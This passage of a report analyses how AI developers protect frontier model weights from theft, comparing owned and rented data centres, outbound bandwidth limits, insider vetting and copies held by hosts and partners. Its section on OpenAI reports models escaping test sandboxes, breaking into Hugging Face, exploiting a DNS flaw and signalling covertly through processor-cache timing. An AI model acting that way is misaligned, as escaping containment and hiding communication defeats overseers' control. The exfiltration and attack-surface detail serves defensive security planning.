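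Hiding the theft makes it slower. If the attacker used only a tenth of the 1-megabit connection to blend in with normal traffic, the copy would take about five years. A leading state might be willing to wait that long, but the model would probably be out of date by then.

The limit works only if the useful outputs are much smaller than the weights. The table shows how quickly the outputs approach the size of the weights when a model serves many people. The figures are based on an assumed 50 tokens a second per answer and four bytes per token, and they exclude encryption and other overheads.

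| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Answers it can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 625 |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 6,250 |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 6.25 million |

A limit of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data could be enough for a research team that mostly reads text. A popular chatbot would need a limit so high that a thief could steal the model in an afternoon. Images and video would reach the limit much faster than text.

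Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer needs other controls if the assumption fails, but they don't specify a replacement that works as well. They do suggest ways to keep the outputs small. The enclave could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine many results into a summary. It could also release only a high-level research plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

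Even a strict limit can't protect algorithmic secrets, which can be just a couple of lines of code, as the Task Force's co-leader notes in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025).

Ownership makes little difference to the arithmetic, since a tenant can install the same limiting device as an owner. The limit holds only if every route out passes through that device. IAPS warns that attackers can move weights through the separate networks administrators use to manage machines, as well as through the main network. A tenant that limits its own connection but not the landlord's management network therefore leaves attackers a way around the limit.

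### What ordinary data centre standards miss

A developer building such a cluster would get limited help from the standards that data centres normally follow. FAI examined the most widely used ones, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST frameworks, and found that none was designed for AI training. Many of their controls still apply, but the standards focus on traffic entering and leaving the data centre. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the chips, over connections with no point where security equipment could inspect it.

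The standards also include too little guidance on checkpoints. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, so they can restart after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers can't easily do without checkpoints. But each one is a portable copy of the model. FAI advises developers to guard the places that store checkpoints as strictly as their most privileged systems.

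The management network is another weak point. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the machine remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not notice an attacker who uses it. FAI warns that a break-in on this network could spread across a whole cluster. A tenant that leases an empty building and installs its own servers can run the network itself, but one that rents servers from a cloud company usually has to leave at least part of it to the provider.

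Rented servers can also carry malicious code from earlier customers. Guo and Tomlinson explain that someone with full access to a server, such as a customer renting the whole machine, may be able to plant such code in its firmware. The code can survive replacing the operating system and even the hard drive. A renting developer could receive an infected machine, but so could an integrated firm's own AI team if the firm moves servers between its cloud customers and its research. Using new servers for only one purpose would avoid this problem in both cases.

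NIST's draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. It mentions that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of data passing through their gateways, but does not propose a specific limit. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centre security still lacks established standards and guidelines.

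More detailed rules are in development. At NIST's July 2026 workshop, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, which adapts the US government's rules for secure rooms to frontier AI data centres. Anyone who starts building now has to guess the final requirements, so a tenant needs a lease that specifies who pays for later changes.

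### What an owner can arrange

An owner can choose the land, place the fences and guard posts, and decide which technicians work inside. These advantages are smaller for data centres the firm has already built. According to IAPS, security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and some cannot be added later. An integrated firm with dozens of ordinary data centres may therefore have to build a new one for its most sensitive weights, just as a landlord would have to build one for a tenant.

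A tenant can get much of the same control by leasing a dedicated building before construction begins. It can install its own servers, hire the guards and refuse entry to anyone it hasn't approved. Landlords seem willing to discuss such arrangements, since data centre operators helped write the SL5 draft, but that doesn't show they would accept the terms. A landlord might charge heavily for shielding and mantraps that few other customers would want if the tenant left.

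The landlord would probably still control some systems, especially power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues call for dedicated equipment to stop attackers from learning secrets by measuring the power lines. They leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire protection when several secure areas share them, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building or could occupy a separate room or set of racks. If a room is enough, a developer could rent part of a larger site but would have to worry about what the neighbours and the landlord can do to the shared systems.

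Inspection may be slightly better in a leased building. The draft lets the developer's own chief security officer certify that a site meets the rules, though it states that this may mean less than government accreditation. In an owned data centre, the officer would certify a building that colleagues built, perhaps under pressure to open it on time. A tenant's officer would check another company's work and could refuse to accept the building until the landlord fixed any faults. However, the tenant might be in just as much of a hurry.

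Both face the problem of where researchers work. Thiergart said in her talk that getting all the frontier engineers to move to data centres in the desert would be extremely hard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports a similar view from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean putting research teams inside them, "in Iowa or elsewhere in the world".

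The draft proposes connecting secure offices in ordinary cities to the isolated network. Each office needs the same kind of construction, entry controls and supervision as the other parts of the SL5 Network. Owning the data centre doesn't help much with this, because an integrated firm and a renting developer both need secure rooms near their employees. The technicians who maintain the enclave still have to work on site, and both kinds of company have to vet them.

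### Customers on the wrong side of the wall

The SL5 draft excludes publicly accessible systems from the isolated network, which conflicts with how AI companies earn money. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that people can use ChatGPT only if their requests can reach the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart asked in her talk whether developers could still run models for users at all at SL5. RAND's secure inference data centres would allow some use, but only with limited connectivity.

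Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to get more value from using its models for research inside the company than from selling access to them. It could keep its best model in an enclave and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres. Isolation would protect the best model only as long as the company kept its weights off public servers.

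The conflict affects every developer with customers, but an integrated firm loses more flexibility. Google, for example, can give a machine to whichever of its researchers, other businesses or cloud customers needs it most. It could not use machines in a Weight Enclave for search queries or customers' programs when its researchers didn't need them. A developer that rents would also waste money if its dedicated building were only half used, but it would have fewer other businesses that could have used the spare capacity.

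Guo and Tomlinson warn that customers who share machines may try to attack one another or read data that an earlier program left in a chip's memory. If an integrated firm removes its cloud customers, no outside party is left on the machines. This is the simplest arrangement, and owning the data centre makes it easier to achieve, but the firm gives up the income from sharing.

Training across several sites causes a second conflict. Developers do this because one site may lack the power, cooling or space for the largest models. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between sites or pose as one of them.

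The SL5 draft avoids much of this risk by forbidding direct network connections between enclaves. But sites that train together have to exchange updates constantly, and sending one 2-terabyte update through a 1-megabit-per-second limit would take the same 185 days as stealing the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest training separately and exchanging updates once a day on physical drives. They call this speculative and accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules.

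Microsoft's private fibre network would therefore be of little use for connecting enclaves, even though few renting developers could build anything similar. A renting developer with machines in several landlords' data centres would face the same restriction. The advantage would go to whichever company could get enough power and chips in one place, whether by building or leasing.

If neighbouring buildings on a guarded campus count as one facility, a company that controls the whole campus could run protected cables between them and train a much larger model than it could in one building. An owner would have this control from the start. A tenant with one building would need the landlord's permission to expand, and another customer might already occupy the building next door.

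### The closest public example

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it runs or plans a cluster of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier developers do not reach SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most of them were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was her impression, not the result of an audit, and developers may have improved since or kept their most secure sites secret.

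OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power, has taken the most visible step towards isolation. In October 2026 it announced that it was training its frontier models without internet access. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models practise browsing and using applications in an "offline world" of saved web pages. Anthropic also cut internet access for its internal evaluations, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

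OpenAI made the change mainly to stop its own models from escaping. In July 2026, models in a test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The change may also make weight theft harder, but it falls well short of the SL5 design. OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely, Clubic reports, so the machines are not fully isolated, and an attacker who took over a researcher's account might be able to reach them.

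OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to close every connection. After the July incident, the company reduced its models' access to the internet but kept some links to services for measurements, logs and logins. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then used AI agents to look for weaknesses, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. On 20 September, a model got out through a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October to strengthen the barriers.

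The agents also found ways to escape from virtual machines, the software compartments that separate programs on one computer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents could also communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Software barriers on shared hardware can fail in ways their designers didn't expect, which supports the SL5 draft's preference for separate machines and physical limits. OpenAI could make its changes without owning the data centres, but its announcement does not mention shielded racks, an outbound bandwidth limit or a dedicated building.

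In August, before the second pause, OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards for its research environments, which isolated them only partially, had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A full SL5 cluster would also require the building and secure offices, and would reduce flexibility. InfoCom reports that Adler doubted the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An integrated firm might be better able to afford the cluster, but it would still bear the same burden while its competitors kept their models connected.

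## Employees, contractors and the number of people who can reach the weights

Even the most isolated cluster needs people to train the model, maintain the machines and manage the keys, and any of them could steal the weights or help someone else do it. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Integrated firms need more staff to run every layer, but most of their employees have nothing to do with the weights. The number of people who can copy the weights matters more than the total number of employees, and it depends on the company's rules as well as its size.

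### Headcount and access

Suppose each person who can copy the weights has an independent 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year. If n people can copy them, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who can copy the weights | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 78% | More than 99% |

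By this measure, a company with 100,000 employees, 30 of whom can copy the weights, is far safer than a company with 1,500 employees who all can. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the real rate must vary with people's pay, grievances and debts. The measure also covers only insiders who decide to steal on their own. A foreign intelligence service would look for whoever is easiest to bribe or threaten, and it has more people to choose from when more employees have access.

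A company can easily undercount the people who can reach its weights. An administrator who can change the access rules can give himself access, and an engineer who can edit the software that protects the weights may be able to disable that protection. RAND therefore treats code and settings that affect the system's security as sensitive, along with the weights themselves. An accurate count for an integrated firm would include some of its cloud and data centre staff as well as its AI researchers.

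Total headcount still has some effect. Every employee has an account that an outsider could take over, as the attackers did with the account of the engineer who joined Microsoft through an acquisition. A large firm also has more jobs in which a spy could start before moving to a more sensitive team. RAND notes that cutting the number of people with access to the weights also helps, because an attacker who poses as an employee gets only what that employee could reach.

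### How few people are enough

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that nobody can secure the weights without a drastic cut, for example to the "low tens". Others replied that such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The disagreement is partly about research, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, and a strict limit would stop many researchers from working as they do now.

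RAND's SL3 measures take a middle position by setting a different limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. If the three groups don't overlap, 170 people have access in one of these ways. At the assumed rate of 0.1 percent per person per year, the chance that at least one of them turns dishonest in a year is 16 percent. But only the 20 who can make copies could easily take the whole model, and the chance that at least one of those 20 turns dishonest is about 2 percent.

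The limits work only if the software enforces them. RAND suggests letting researchers fine-tune a model through two narrow functions. One accepts inputs and returns the model's results, and the other accepts corrections and works out how they affect the inputs. Neither reveals the weights. The security team has to check such functions carefully, because a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time lets anyone who calls it often enough copy the whole model.

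Researchers who need more freedom could get a monthly allowance of output. RAND's example is one gigabyte per person, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 167 years to extract a 2-terabyte model, but fifty accounts would need only 40 months. If the thieves reduced 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which RAND says still gives decent performance, fifty accounts would need ten months. The number of people therefore matters even when each of them can take very little. RAND also suggests a stricter limit for everyone combined of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, under which extracting the 4-bit copy would take at least 25 years.

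These interfaces reduce the disagreement but don't end it. The experts who wanted very few people to have access were worried about people who could take the model, and good interfaces would let most researchers work without that ability. But the same experts also disagreed about output limits, which some thought were extremely useful and easy to live with and others thought were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

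### Five levels of vetting

RAND's SL3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening for those with access to weights. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by assigning every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights.

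Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background disclosure modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company can check it only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know the candidate. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

The obligations grow with the level. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel. SenL-5 custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal record checks and account audits at the low end to close observation of how custodians use the most sensitive systems.

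Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them has to be a SenL-5 custodian. Technical measures can enforce joint approval, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. If each of 30 people has a 0.1 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 3 percent, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.04 percent. With 1,500 people, requiring two lowers the chance only from 78 to 44 percent. Two dishonest people would still have to find each other and approve the same operation, so the real risk from independent thieves should be lower. It could be higher if a state recruited two people. In its explanation of two-person approval, NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

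The draft's rules for buildings could make it hard to keep the number of custodians small. Only SenL-5 custodians may go unescorted and two people must always be present, so a site staffed round the clock needs two custodians for 168 hours a week, or at least nine working 40 hours each. Thirty custodians could cover only three such sites, without counting holidays or time spent escorting technicians. The protected areas also include researchers' secure offices, so the rules, if read literally, would require every researcher to have either the highest clearance or a permanent escort. An integrated firm that wanted enclaves in many of its data centres would have to clear many more people than a developer with one or two.

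The draft describes its system as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but the doubts it raises about private vetting are reasonable. A company can check criminal records and talk to former colleagues, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues list three ways to get government help: classified contracts, information-sharing agreements, and new laws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect companies to need vetting to government standards, and perhaps government assistance, to protect ideas from states. Owning chips or data centres doesn't give a company any of these powers, although a firm that already does classified work for the government may find it easier to get help through classified contracts.

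Vetting records also create a new risk. RAND describes how attackers based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management with a login stolen from a subcontractor and gained access to tens of millions of SF-86 records. A spy could learn from a developer's vetting records who has debts, relatives abroad or secrets to hide, so the records would need nearly as much protection as the weights.

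### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

The best-documented insider theft at an integrated AI firm was of information about chips and data centres. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of this information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

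The pages described Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention model weights. While taking the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

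In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand for now. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The court's findings so far suggest that Ding is closer to the insider in RAND's SL3 than to a state agent.

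Integration made this theft possible, because Google designs chips and builds its own supercomputers. A developer that rents leaves most such secrets with its suppliers. The theft could also endanger weights indirectly, since a detailed description of the machines might help an attacker find flaws in them. However, it doesn't show that integration makes the weights easier to copy. Limits on outbound data designed to protect weights would not have stopped this theft, because the documents were much smaller than a model. At a generous one megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte model, and would take under five hours to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection.

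The case is more worrying as a test of supervision. Google employed Ding directly, owned the network he copied from and ran the cloud service he copied to, yet his uploads continued for about eleven months. Prosecutors said that he never told Google about his Chinese companies, and that he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China so that he appeared to be working from his office.

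At SenL-3, the SL5 draft's rules would have required Ding to report his foreign contacts and second job, and at SenL-4, his travel. These rules depend on honest answers, and Ding seems unlikely to have given them. The draft's mantraps require a second proof of identity, which would have made it harder for someone else to use his badge. Comparing badge records with the locations of his logins might also have exposed the trick, and an integrated firm has both kinds of record.

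Linwei Ding's sentence is unlikely to deter many thieves. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Judge Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of Ding's crime, so he went above it. A person who could sell a frontier model for millions of dollars might still risk a similar sentence. Integrated firms and renting developers therefore both have to rely mainly on preventing theft.

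### xAI's claims about a departing engineer

xAI, now SpaceXAI, owns most of the computing power it uses, but its dispute with OpenAI was about employees who changed jobs. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI staff had taken confidential information to their new employer, including source code related to its Grok chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from filing it again. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate its secrets. xAI had also failed to show that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

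The case is weak evidence about theft because the court rejected the claims against OpenAI, and the reported allegations concern source code, not weights. But it does show a risk that owning data centres can't remove. Engineers need to read and change source code to do their jobs, and competitors want to hire people who know it. A developer that rents data centres has the same problem. Weights are easier to protect than source code from someone who is about to leave, because very few jobs require a person to take a copy away.

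### One employer or a landlord's staff

Having one employer for every layer should make vetting easier. An integrated firm can apply the same checks to a chip designer, a cloud administrator and a data centre technician, and it can suspend any of them immediately. It can also combine their personnel records with computer logs. NIST advises insider threat teams to use both, because there is compelling evidence that conflicts with colleagues and continuing resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. A developer that rents its infrastructure can do this for its own staff, but it would not normally see the provider's personnel files.

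The benefit depends on whether the firm uses its authority. A large firm may employ people in many countries, and the SL5 draft notes that permitted monitoring varies with local law. The firm may also hire contractors for maintenance, cleaning and guarding. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that record keystrokes. A company that owns its building is exposed to the same trick if it doesn't check who comes in at night.

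A developer that rents its computers usually has fewer employees to vet, but administrators at the company it rents from may also be able to copy the weights. Suppose that 30 of the developer's employees and 200 of those administrators can do so. If each person has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 21 percent. An integrated firm that employs all 230 people itself has the same risk, so the renting developer's shorter payroll doesn't make the weights safer in this example.

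Better vetting helps the integrated firm more. If each company halves the risk from the people it vets, the integrated firm's total risk falls to about 11 percent because it vets all 230, while the renting developer's falls only to about 19 percent because it vets just its own 30. The renting developer can make up the difference by persuading the landlord to vet its administrators equally well, or by using technical limits that stop them from reading the weights. Renting would be safer if the landlord already vetted its staff more strictly than most AI companies do.

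RAND's requirements restrict the role of a data centre's owner more as the security level rises. At SL2, a standard cloud provider's data centre satisfies the rule that only authorised people may enter. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security company has to handle physical security instead of the building's owner, and no outside service may have access to the weights. A developer that rents can meet these conditions only if its contract and its technology keep the owner's staff out. The ban on outside access would not cover an integrated firm's own administrators, so the firm would have to exclude them through its own access limits.

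Contracts can extend vetting to some outsiders. The SL5 draft assigns sensitivity levels to the staff of outside companies that develop critical components, and NIST's explanation of that control includes giving the customer a list of everyone authorised to do the work. A large tenant could ask for a similar list of the administrators and technicians who can reach its machines. It would then know how many people have access and could object to a sudden increase.

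The list of people who can reach the weights would also have to include the infrastructure provider's contractors. In 2022 a criminal group got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies. Even if those companies had vetted all their own employees, they could still have been exposed through someone who worked for Okta's vendor.

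## Copies of the weights held by partners and landlords

Vetting every technician at one data centre protects only the copy of the weights stored there. Popular models run at many sites, often under several owners, and a thief needs only one copy. Each site adds to the risk of theft, much as each path into a single company does, so the total risk is at least as high as the risk at the least secure site.

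If a developer keeps its weights at two sites with a 1 percent risk each and a third with a 10 percent risk, the total risk is about 12 percent. Removing the weights from the third site lowers it to about 2 percent.

A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, applies the same logic to rented computing. It argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers, and concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking a promise in its safety policy to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its models. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how one reads the policy, but the rule is sound wherever a host's staff can read the weights or obtain the key that decrypts them. Confidential computing could weaken the rule by preventing the host from reading the weights, though cheap physical attacks like TEE.fail limit how far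 a developer can rely on it. The rule also sets only an upper limit on security, so a young company with a small security team might still protect its weights better in Amazon's data centres than in its own.

The number of sites that hold the weights matters more than the number of running copies. A 2-terabyte model fills the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a cluster of 220,000 chips could hold 8,800 complete copies. But those copies share the same guards, administrators and network, and an attacker who can take one gains nothing by taking another. A copy under a different owner also exposes the weights to that owner's staff, software and possible mistakes.

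### Anthropic's landlords

Anthropic has contracts for computing power with at least seven other companies. Most of the amounts in the table come from its October 2026 prospectus for a planned stock market listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The information on the CoreWeave deal comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

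| Host | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic | Source for the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Shareholder; develops its own models | Hindustan Times |
| Google | $111 billion | Shareholder; develops Gemini | thezvi |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Develops its own models; large shareholder in OpenAI | thezvi |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Develops Grok | Hindustan Times |
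| CoreWeave | Several years, "multibillion-dollar" | None known | Bloomberg |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion in total, through 2033 and 2034 | None known | thezvi |

Fluidstack, Anthropic's partner for custom data centres, would be an eighth company on the list. A contract does not prove that Claude's weights are already at a site, since some of the contracted capacity is for later years. Anthropic could also use some sites only for work that doesn't involve its best model. The list is therefore an upper estimate of how many of these companies hold frontier weights today.

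The hosts also get the weights in different ways. When Anthropic rents machines, it can install its own software, choose who logs in and keep its own records, within the landlord's limits. When it sells Claude through another company's cloud service, it gives that company the model to run.

The second arrangement can leave the developer with little control, as Amazon's Bedrock service shows. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has a separate account for each model provider in every region where it is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the providers have no access to them. After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock copies the provider's software into the accounts.

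Because the developer can't enter the account, it can't read the requests Amazon's customers make there, but it also can't watch the machines for signs of theft. The weights have to be in the account for the model to run, so Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice an intruder, much as Microsoft's email customers relied on Microsoft in 2023. Amazon's Nitro design, which is supposed to keep Amazon's staff out of customers' memory, should help. But a model sold in ten regions would have ten accounts to protect, and because the same team runs them all, one mistake in its procedures could expose every one.

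### A competitor's supercomputer

The Colossus agreement stands out among these contracts because the landlord develops a rival model. SpaceXAI announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (May 2026) that it would give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic planned to use it to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, so the models those customers use would have to run there. That makes the site more sensitive than one that handles only tests or old models.

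At first, Anthropic and SpaceXAI seemed likely to run their models on separate supercomputers. Anthropic's head of product said the company would use all of Colossus 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI would keep running its own models on Colossus 2. Anthropic would then have been the only tenant of Colossus 1, which is the simplest arrangement to secure.

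Two weeks later, Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's prospectus, which describes agreements that give Anthropic capacity across both supercomputers. According to the same passage, SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. The public descriptions don't establish whether Anthropic has its own machines, rooms and network there. Even if it does, some of the engineers and technicians who support a competitor's training run may work in the same buildings as machines that run Claude.

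Anthropic's computing agreement with SpaceX has grown. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put its value at nearly $45 billion over three years, or $1.25 billion a month. Hindustan Times reports that by October the maximum was $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December.

That money gives SpaceX a strong reason to protect its tenant. If it stole Claude's weights and Anthropic found out, it could lose this income and probably other customers too. It would also struggle to sell Claude under another name without someone noticing. But a competitor could benefit from stolen weights without running the model for customers. Its researchers could study the weights to learn how Anthropic designed the model, or use it privately to produce training data for their own.

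The prospect of losing the hosting income deters individual employees less than it deters SpaceX. An engineer there who plans to start a company, or whom a foreign state has recruited, loses nothing if SpaceX loses a customer. This risk exists at every host, including those with no model of their own. Competition adds to the risk mainly because a rival's employees would know how to use the weights.

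SpaceX is one of several competitors on the list. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. It describes a commercial risk, that they might favour their own products in price or in access to computing power. Google and Amazon have one more reason than SpaceX to guard Claude carefully, because they own shares in Anthropic that could lose value after a theft.

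CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges states or insiders could access information about its models. Any company in this position would probably give investors such a warning, so it is poor evidence of whether Anthropic's hosts are safe.

### Leaving a landlord

Contract terms affect security when a developer needs to move its weights. Under the May agreements with SpaceX, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic learned of a serious weakness at Colossus, it could stop using the site at once and stop paying within about three months. But if SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to move its models to other machines. A hurried move would leave less time to find and delete stray copies of the weights, such as one an engineer left on a storage server.

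The larger cloud contracts have the opposite problem. The *Wall Street Journal*, as thezvi quotes it, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed sums "regardless of actual usage" and can't cancel most of its cloud agreements. Anthropic could still remove its weights from a host it no longer trusted, but it would go on paying for the unused machines. This would create considerable pressure to accept a security weakness and keep using the host, especially for a company short of computing power.

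Encryption makes it easier for a developer to leave a host when a contract ends. If every stored copy at the site is encrypted and the developer alone holds the key, destroying the key makes all of those copies useless, including forgotten backups. If the host has ever held the key or a readable copy, the developer has to trust it to delete everything, because no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

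### Microsoft's right to OpenAI's models

A landlord has no right to read its tenant's weights, but Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gives it the right to use OpenAI's models as well as host them.

The October 2025 agreement sets out these rights in the most detail. According to Microsoft (2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end sooner. The agreement excludes several things from that category, including model architecture, model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of them.

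The research category includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Under the October terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to that category until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first. A developer that withheld its best model from customers for safety could therefore still have to give a partner some access to it.

The two companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) reports that its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention weights or repeat the earlier definitions, so the October terms are the best public guide to what the licence covers, though the full contract may have changed them.

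Microsoft may exercise its legal right to OpenAI's models only through systems that OpenAI controls, or it may have its own copies for its own products. Neither announcement describes the technical arrangements. But the right itself changes what security can achieve. Confidential computing can keep out a landlord that has no legitimate reason to read the weights, whereas a licensee entitled to modify and run a model needs some way to use it. OpenAI would have to protect that copy through contract terms and Microsoft's own security, which the Cyber Safety Review Board found inadequate in 2024.

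The April agreement also lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. Until then, OpenAI could offer its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, only through Microsoft's Azure cloud, except to US national security customers. That restriction had a commercial purpose, but it would also have limited how many companies held copies of the weights.

OpenAI had already agreed in 2025 to use Google's cloud to run its services, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. In February 2026 it made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. With Oracle and CoreWeave, that brings OpenAI to at least five outside hosts. Designing the Jalapeño chip does not reduce that number, because OpenAI plans to put the chips in partners' data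 centres.

### Where an integrated firm's copies go

Google can run Gemini for the public without an outside host because it owns the data centres, and customers can build on Gemini through Google's own cloud. Anthropic needs other companies' machines to run Claude, and it sells through their clouds because many customers already buy their computing there. Google's data centres remove the need for outside machines, and its large cloud business reduces the need to sell through rivals' platforms, although Google gives up some sales if it keeps Gemini off them.

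Microsoft and Meta, which are also integrated, benefit less because both rent some of their capacity. If either runs its best model on rented machines, it has the same problem as a developer that rents. A chip shortage can push even a very rich company to do this.

Selling to customers who won't use a public cloud creates another kind of partner copy. A bank, hospital or defence ministry may have to keep its data inside its own building, so the model has to run there too. Running Gemini at such a site puts its weights in a building that Google neither owns nor guards. Google is preparing for more such sales, since it plans to let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres.

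Copies held by customers could outweigh the security benefit of having no landlord. In an invented example, a developer that rented from seven hosts, each with a 1 percent risk of theft, would face a total risk of about 7 percent. An integrated firm with no landlords that placed the same model with 50 customers, each with a risk of only 0.5 percent, would face about 22 percent. Some customers would be much more secure than this, since a military site may be better guarded than any commercial data centre. But an ordinary company's server room could be far less secure, and the company would have unlimited time to attempt a physical attack on the machine.

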